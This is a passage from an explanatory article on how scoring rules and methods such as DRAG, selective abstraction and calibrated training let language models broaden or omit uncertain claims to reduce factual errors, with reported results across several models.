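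Replies shorter than 2,000 characters get a bonus at the same rate. Taken literally, the rule would give nearly 12 points to a one-line reply that met no criteria. That is a poor score, but the bonus lets a short, vague reply match a longer one without meeting many criteria.

Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule on MLCR-AA, a test of reasoning about long medical records. A reply passes only if at least two of three judging models find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. A vague reply therefore fails if it leaves out part of the answer, while adding detail risks a contradiction that would also fail the reply. The best strategy is to answer every part of the question and add nothing doubtful. However, a reply with one wrong detail gets the same zero as one that is wrong throughout.

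When answers are lists, a scoring rule can also remove the reward for naming every possibility. In ITBench-AA, another test run by Artificial Analysis, AI agents try to find the causes of a failure in a computer system. An agent scores 0 if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that are true.

Suppose someone applied this rule to a question about precursors for a film, where four candidates are equally likely and only one is right. A model that names one of them scores 1 a quarter of the time. A model that names two scores 0.5 half the time, and a model that names all four always scores 0.25. The expected score is 0.25 in every case. If one candidate is more likely than the others, naming it alone gives the highest expected score, so padding the answer with the others lowers it.

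## Methods that fit an answer's detail to what the model knows

A model needs a way to estimate which details are likely to be correct, so that it can include those and leave out the rest. It can, for example, compare several answers it has generated to the same question, or give each claim a confidence score. Researchers have used both approaches in methods that choose, for example, whether to answer a question about Einstein's date of birth with "14 March 1879", "1879" or "I don't know".

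### What several answers have in common

Yona and colleagues proposed one of the simplest methods, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). It has two steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Have a language model state what the answers have in common, or reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

When the team asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three are wrong (he was born on 1 December), but they agree on the year, so DRAG would answer "1958". Taking more samples or adding randomness produces more disagreement, which makes the final answers broader.

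The team tested DRAG on about 12,000 questions with two versions of Google's PaLM 2. Its accuracy was nearly 20 points higher when they accepted correct answers at any level of detail than when they accepted only the most specific one. For ordinary answers, the difference was about 5 points. The 20-point gap measures how often DRAG gave a correct but coarse answer, not how much it improved on the model's ordinary answers.

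The direct comparison shows a smaller improvement. For the smaller PaLM 2 model, DRAG cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%, raised correct but coarse answers from about 5% to 20%, and replied "I don't know" to 7% of the questions. By subtraction, fully specific correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG also broadened or withheld some answers that were right. Telling the model it could say "I don't know" reduced errors by about as much, but the model then declined up to 20% of the questions and gave few coarse answers.

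DRAG seemed to help most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less well known, the share of fully specific correct answers fell steeply, but the share of answers that were correct at some level of detail levelled off. Some of the coarser correct answers may be guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

DRAG takes a lot of computation because it generates several answers to every question and then combines them. Small models can also fail at combining the answers. When Ellinger and Groh tried DRAG on LFM2.5-1.2B, some outputs repeated parts of the prompt, and accuracy on dates fell from 14% to 9%.

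### Broadening one claim at a time

In a long answer, a model may be sure of some claims and unsure of others, even within one sentence. Selective abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues developed, treats each claim separately:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims, about 50 for a typical biography.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
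4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe".
5. It rates its confidence in each version, using its rating of the original claim as a starting point.
6. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if every version falls short.
7. It combines the chosen claims into a new text.

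The starting point in step 5 helps to stop the model from rating a vaguer version below the original claim.

The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor that was mostly wrong. Goren and colleagues applied selective abstraction to it with two different thresholds:

| Threshold | What the biography gives for Cukor's birth | Unsupported claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
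| None | August 4 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | The 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 38% | 68% |
| 98 | The 1890s | 17% | 18% |

Cukor was born in New York in July 1899, so only the version with the highest threshold is entirely correct about his birth, and it contains very little else.

The last two columns show what Goren and colleagues call risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims that an automated fact-checker couldn't support from Wikipedia. Coverage is the information in the new answer divided by the information in the original. A claim counts as more information the more it narrows down the possibilities.

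Each threshold gives one pair of values for risk and coverage. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve, which shows how many errors remain at each level of retained information. A lower curve is better. To compare methods with a single number, the team used the area under the curve,

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ,

where φ is coverage and R(φ) is the risk at that coverage.

The main comparison was with deleting every claim below the threshold. The team used two sets of prompts: the biographies from FActScore and open-ended questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects such as astronomy and biology. Selective abstraction reduced the area for all five models:

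| Model | Reduction on FActScore prompts | Reduction on LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.22% | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.47% | 9.93% |
| Average | 20.68% | 13.24% |

The 20% and 35% figures are relative reductions in the area, not percentage-point gains in accuracy. For GPT-5.2 on the biographies, the area fell from 0.116 to 0.075.

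Choosing from a series of vaguer versions adds less than the table might suggest. Selective abstraction's advantage over having the model rewrite each uncertain claim once was only 7% on FActScore and 8% on LongFact. Selective abstraction did much better than DRAG, which Goren and colleagues adapted to long texts by combining five complete answers. At the same coverage, DRAG's risk averaged 16 percentage points higher on FActScore's biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact.

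GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction, yet its original answers usually won the blind preference test. These results are compatible because the area covers a wide range of thresholds, including ones that remove most of the information. A better curve therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular answer on it will be more useful.

Selective abstraction also makes answers slower. In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-20b took 8.5 seconds per answer on its own and about 80 seconds with selective abstraction. Letting the model reason for longer took 88.5 seconds and left 80% of claims unsupported. Selective abstraction with a threshold of 80 left 64% unsupported, but kept only 36% of the information.

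Rebuilding the text introduces few new errors. Models used as judges rated 96% of the chosen claims as fully preserved in the final text, 2% as omitted and 0.2% as changed in meaning.

### Why the confidence score matters

Suppose an answer has ten equally informative claims, two of which are false. Suppose also that broadening a false claim makes it true, and that broadening any claim removes 30% of its information, as replacing "London" with "England" does. A model that can identify the two false claims can broaden only those, which corrects both and keeps 94% of the answer's information. If a model's confidence ratings are unrelated to whether its claims are true, it must broaden all ten to be sure of correcting both, which keeps only 70%.

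Goren and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence, using biographies by gpt-oss-120b. The second column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 50% is no better than chance:

| Confidence score | Correct claim scores higher | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating from 0 to 100 | 74% | 0.44 |
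| Average log-probability of the claim's words | 69% | 0.52 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false | 35% | 0.69 |

The better a score separated correct claims from incorrect ones, the fewer errors remained for the same amount of information. The test covered only one model and one kind of task, so a different score might work better for another model. Broadening claims was still better than deleting them when both methods used the log-probability score, with a 26.8% smaller area.

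### Aiming for a particular error rate

A confidence rating of 98 doesn't mean that a claim has a 98% chance of being true. In the Cukor biography, about one in six claims remained unsupported even with a threshold of 98, though some may be true but missing from Wikipedia.

A developer who wants a particular error rate can instead choose the threshold using questions whose answers they can check. Goren and colleagues find, for each claim in such a calibration set, the lowest threshold at which selective abstraction gives a correct version. If the original claim is correct, this threshold is zero. They sort the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and, for a target error rate α, choose the one in position

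(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 claims and a target of 10%, this is the 900th threshold, which is high enough to give correct versions of about 90% of the calibration claims. In tests, the average error rate was close to the target. The guarantee assumes that new claims resemble those in the calibration set, and thresholds chosen on LongFact worked somewhat less well on biographies.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) offers a similar guarantee for short answers. The method samples 100 answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and starts from the largest group. It then adds similar groups step by step, and a language model writes a claim that covers the answers included so far. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, this turned "Kyiv" into "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then widened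 the region to all of Ukraine. The team used half of the SimpleQA questions to decide how many answers a claim should cover. On the other half, accuracy met the guaranteed minimum and stayed close to it, which suggests that the claims weren't much vaguer than necessary.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to broaden claims directly, but its rewrites can go wrong. When they asked it for high confidence, it changed a birth date of May 8, 1994 to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The new description tells the reader almost nothing and doesn't follow from the original date.

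A simpler method for long answers is to keep each claim, replace it with one broader version or omit it. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, score how well the available evidence supports each version and choose thresholds that should keep unsupported claims below 10%. A supported original claim earns 1 point, a supported broader version earns 0.6, an omission earns 0 and an unsupported claim loses 1.

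On 2,280 LongFact prompts, this method raised GPT-5.4's average from 0.846 to 0.913 points per claim. That was about three-quarters of the possible improvement, since choosing versions with perfect knowledge of which ones had support would have scored 0.936. Deleting doubtful claims scored 0.902, only slightly below the method's 0.913. About 92% of GPT-5.4's original claims already had support, so there were few unsupported claims to replace with broader versions.

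In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let users choose what share of an answer's claims should be correct, such as 90% of the claims in a biography. They call this factuality-controlled generation. To create training examples, they took biographies written by Mistral-7B, a small open model, and deleted the claims it was least confident in until the rest met the target. They then trained the model on the shortened biographies. This teaches a model to leave out doubtful details, whereas selective abstraction replaces them with broader ones.

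Before training, Mistral-7B never produced a fully correct biography, even when asked to, but afterwards it did so in 23.6% of cases. When asked for 90% accuracy, it met the target in only 12.6% of cases. A fully correct biography also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

Gong and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model whether each claim was true or false. This kind of score did worse than chance for gpt-oss-120b. It may work better for Mistral-7B, but a different score is an obvious thing to try.

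### Training a model to choose the level itself

Ellinger and Groh trained models to give the right level of detail in their first answer, without sampling or editing at the time of use. They first asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. For each question, they looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported, and rewrote the model's own answers to give that value. If enough answers were usable but no value had that much support, the training answer was "I don't know".

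The team then tested each trained model on people who were not in its training examples. Before training, 19 of Ministral 3 3B's 20 sampled answers gave Judy Garland's birth date as 10 June 1922, and the trained model still gave the full date. Gemma 4 31B originally gave the director David Lean's date of death as 20 April 1991, but he died on 16 April. All 20 of its sampled answers gave April 1991, but the day varied, and after training the model gave only the month and year.

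A small part of the training used other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. For these, Ellinger and Groh checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong alternatives. If only a broader description of the founder passed this check, they trained the model to give that description.

They compared the trained models with the originals, with DRAG and with a simple rule that cuts every answer back to one fixed level. They chose that level after seeing which one scored best on the test, so the rule had an unfair advantage. These are the scores on the utility function that rewards detail and deducts a point for each error:

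| Model | Topic | Original | One fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Places | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
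| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Training improved the three smaller models on both dates and places. It also matched or beat the fixed level of detail in all six comparisons, although in three the difference could easily be due to chance. A model that beats the fixed level must be doing more than making every answer vaguer. For Ministral, which so often got the year right, the trained model scored twice as high as cutting every date back to the year.

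The improvement came from the agreement between answers, not just from extra training. When Ellinger and Groh instead trained LFM2.5 on its own single answers, its scores fell slightly.

Training improved the dates given by Gemma 4 31B, the largest model, but cutting every date back to just the year would have helped much more. The model's score for places fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

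The team also tested the models on kinds of questions it had left out of training, such as who wrote a book. The share of correct answers rose for all four models, including Gemma, from 25% to 36%. Many of the new correct answers were broad. For example, LFM2.5 had named Jean Racine as the author of Voltaire's *Henriade*, but after training it answered "a French author".

But when the team compared answers in pairs, ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, Gemma's original answers won much more often than its answers after training. In 916 of the 1,103 pairs that the original answer won, Gemma had said it didn't know before training and gave a wrong answer afterward.

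The training examples may explain this. "I don't know" was the right response in about 22% of LFM2.5's examples on dates and places but only 2% of Gemma's, because Gemma's 20 answers nearly always agreed on something. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 16 of the 20 answers to agree may have contributed. Requiring all 20 to agree would have raised the average score of Gemma's training answers about dates from 0.26 to 0.36, but they didn't retrain Gemma with this stricter rule. The same rule would have left LFM2.5 with fewer than 40% of its questions on dates, so different models may need different thresholds.

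### When the model is confidently wrong

The chemist Harold Urey was born in April 1893. All 20 of Gemma's sampled answers gave 1898 as his birth year, and so did the model that Ellinger and Groh had trained. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but the samples all agreed, so they gave no sign that a less specific answer was needed. DRAG would have failed in the same way, because it also relies on disagreement between answers.

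Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve this problem. The Cukor biography still states that he died on 11 August 1993, more than ten years after his actual death. Selective abstraction kept the exact date because the model's confidence in it was above the threshold of 75%. Deleting low-confidence claims, as Gong and colleagues do, would also leave such an error in place.

Better confidence estimates therefore let a model remove its errors while losing fewer true details. But methods that rely on the model's own confidence can't catch a false claim to which the model assigns full confidence. Checking claims against outside evidence, as Huang and colleagues do, could catch some of these errors, but it would miss a false claim if the evidence contained the same mistake or the scoring system wrongly judged the claim to be supported.

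The tests also provide little evidence about expert questions. Most of them use encyclopedic facts, such as birthplaces and authors, which fit neatly into levels such as city, country and continent. LongFact also covers scientific subjects, but none of these teams asked specialists to rate the adjusted answers for accuracy.

Technical answers may be harder to broaden while keeping them useful. If a model has low confidence in which magnesium precursor to recommend for growing a film, "a magnesium compound" is more likely to be correct, but it is too vague to run a process with.

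Technical claims also depend on each other more than the facts in a biography do. In ten biographies, Goren and colleagues found 114 links where one claim needed another to be clear, and broadening the claims left only four of these unclear. But a growth rate may be correct only for a particular precursor and temperature. If a model broadens "at 200 °C" to "at moderate temperatures" and leaves the growth rate unchanged, it can turn a true claim into a false one.
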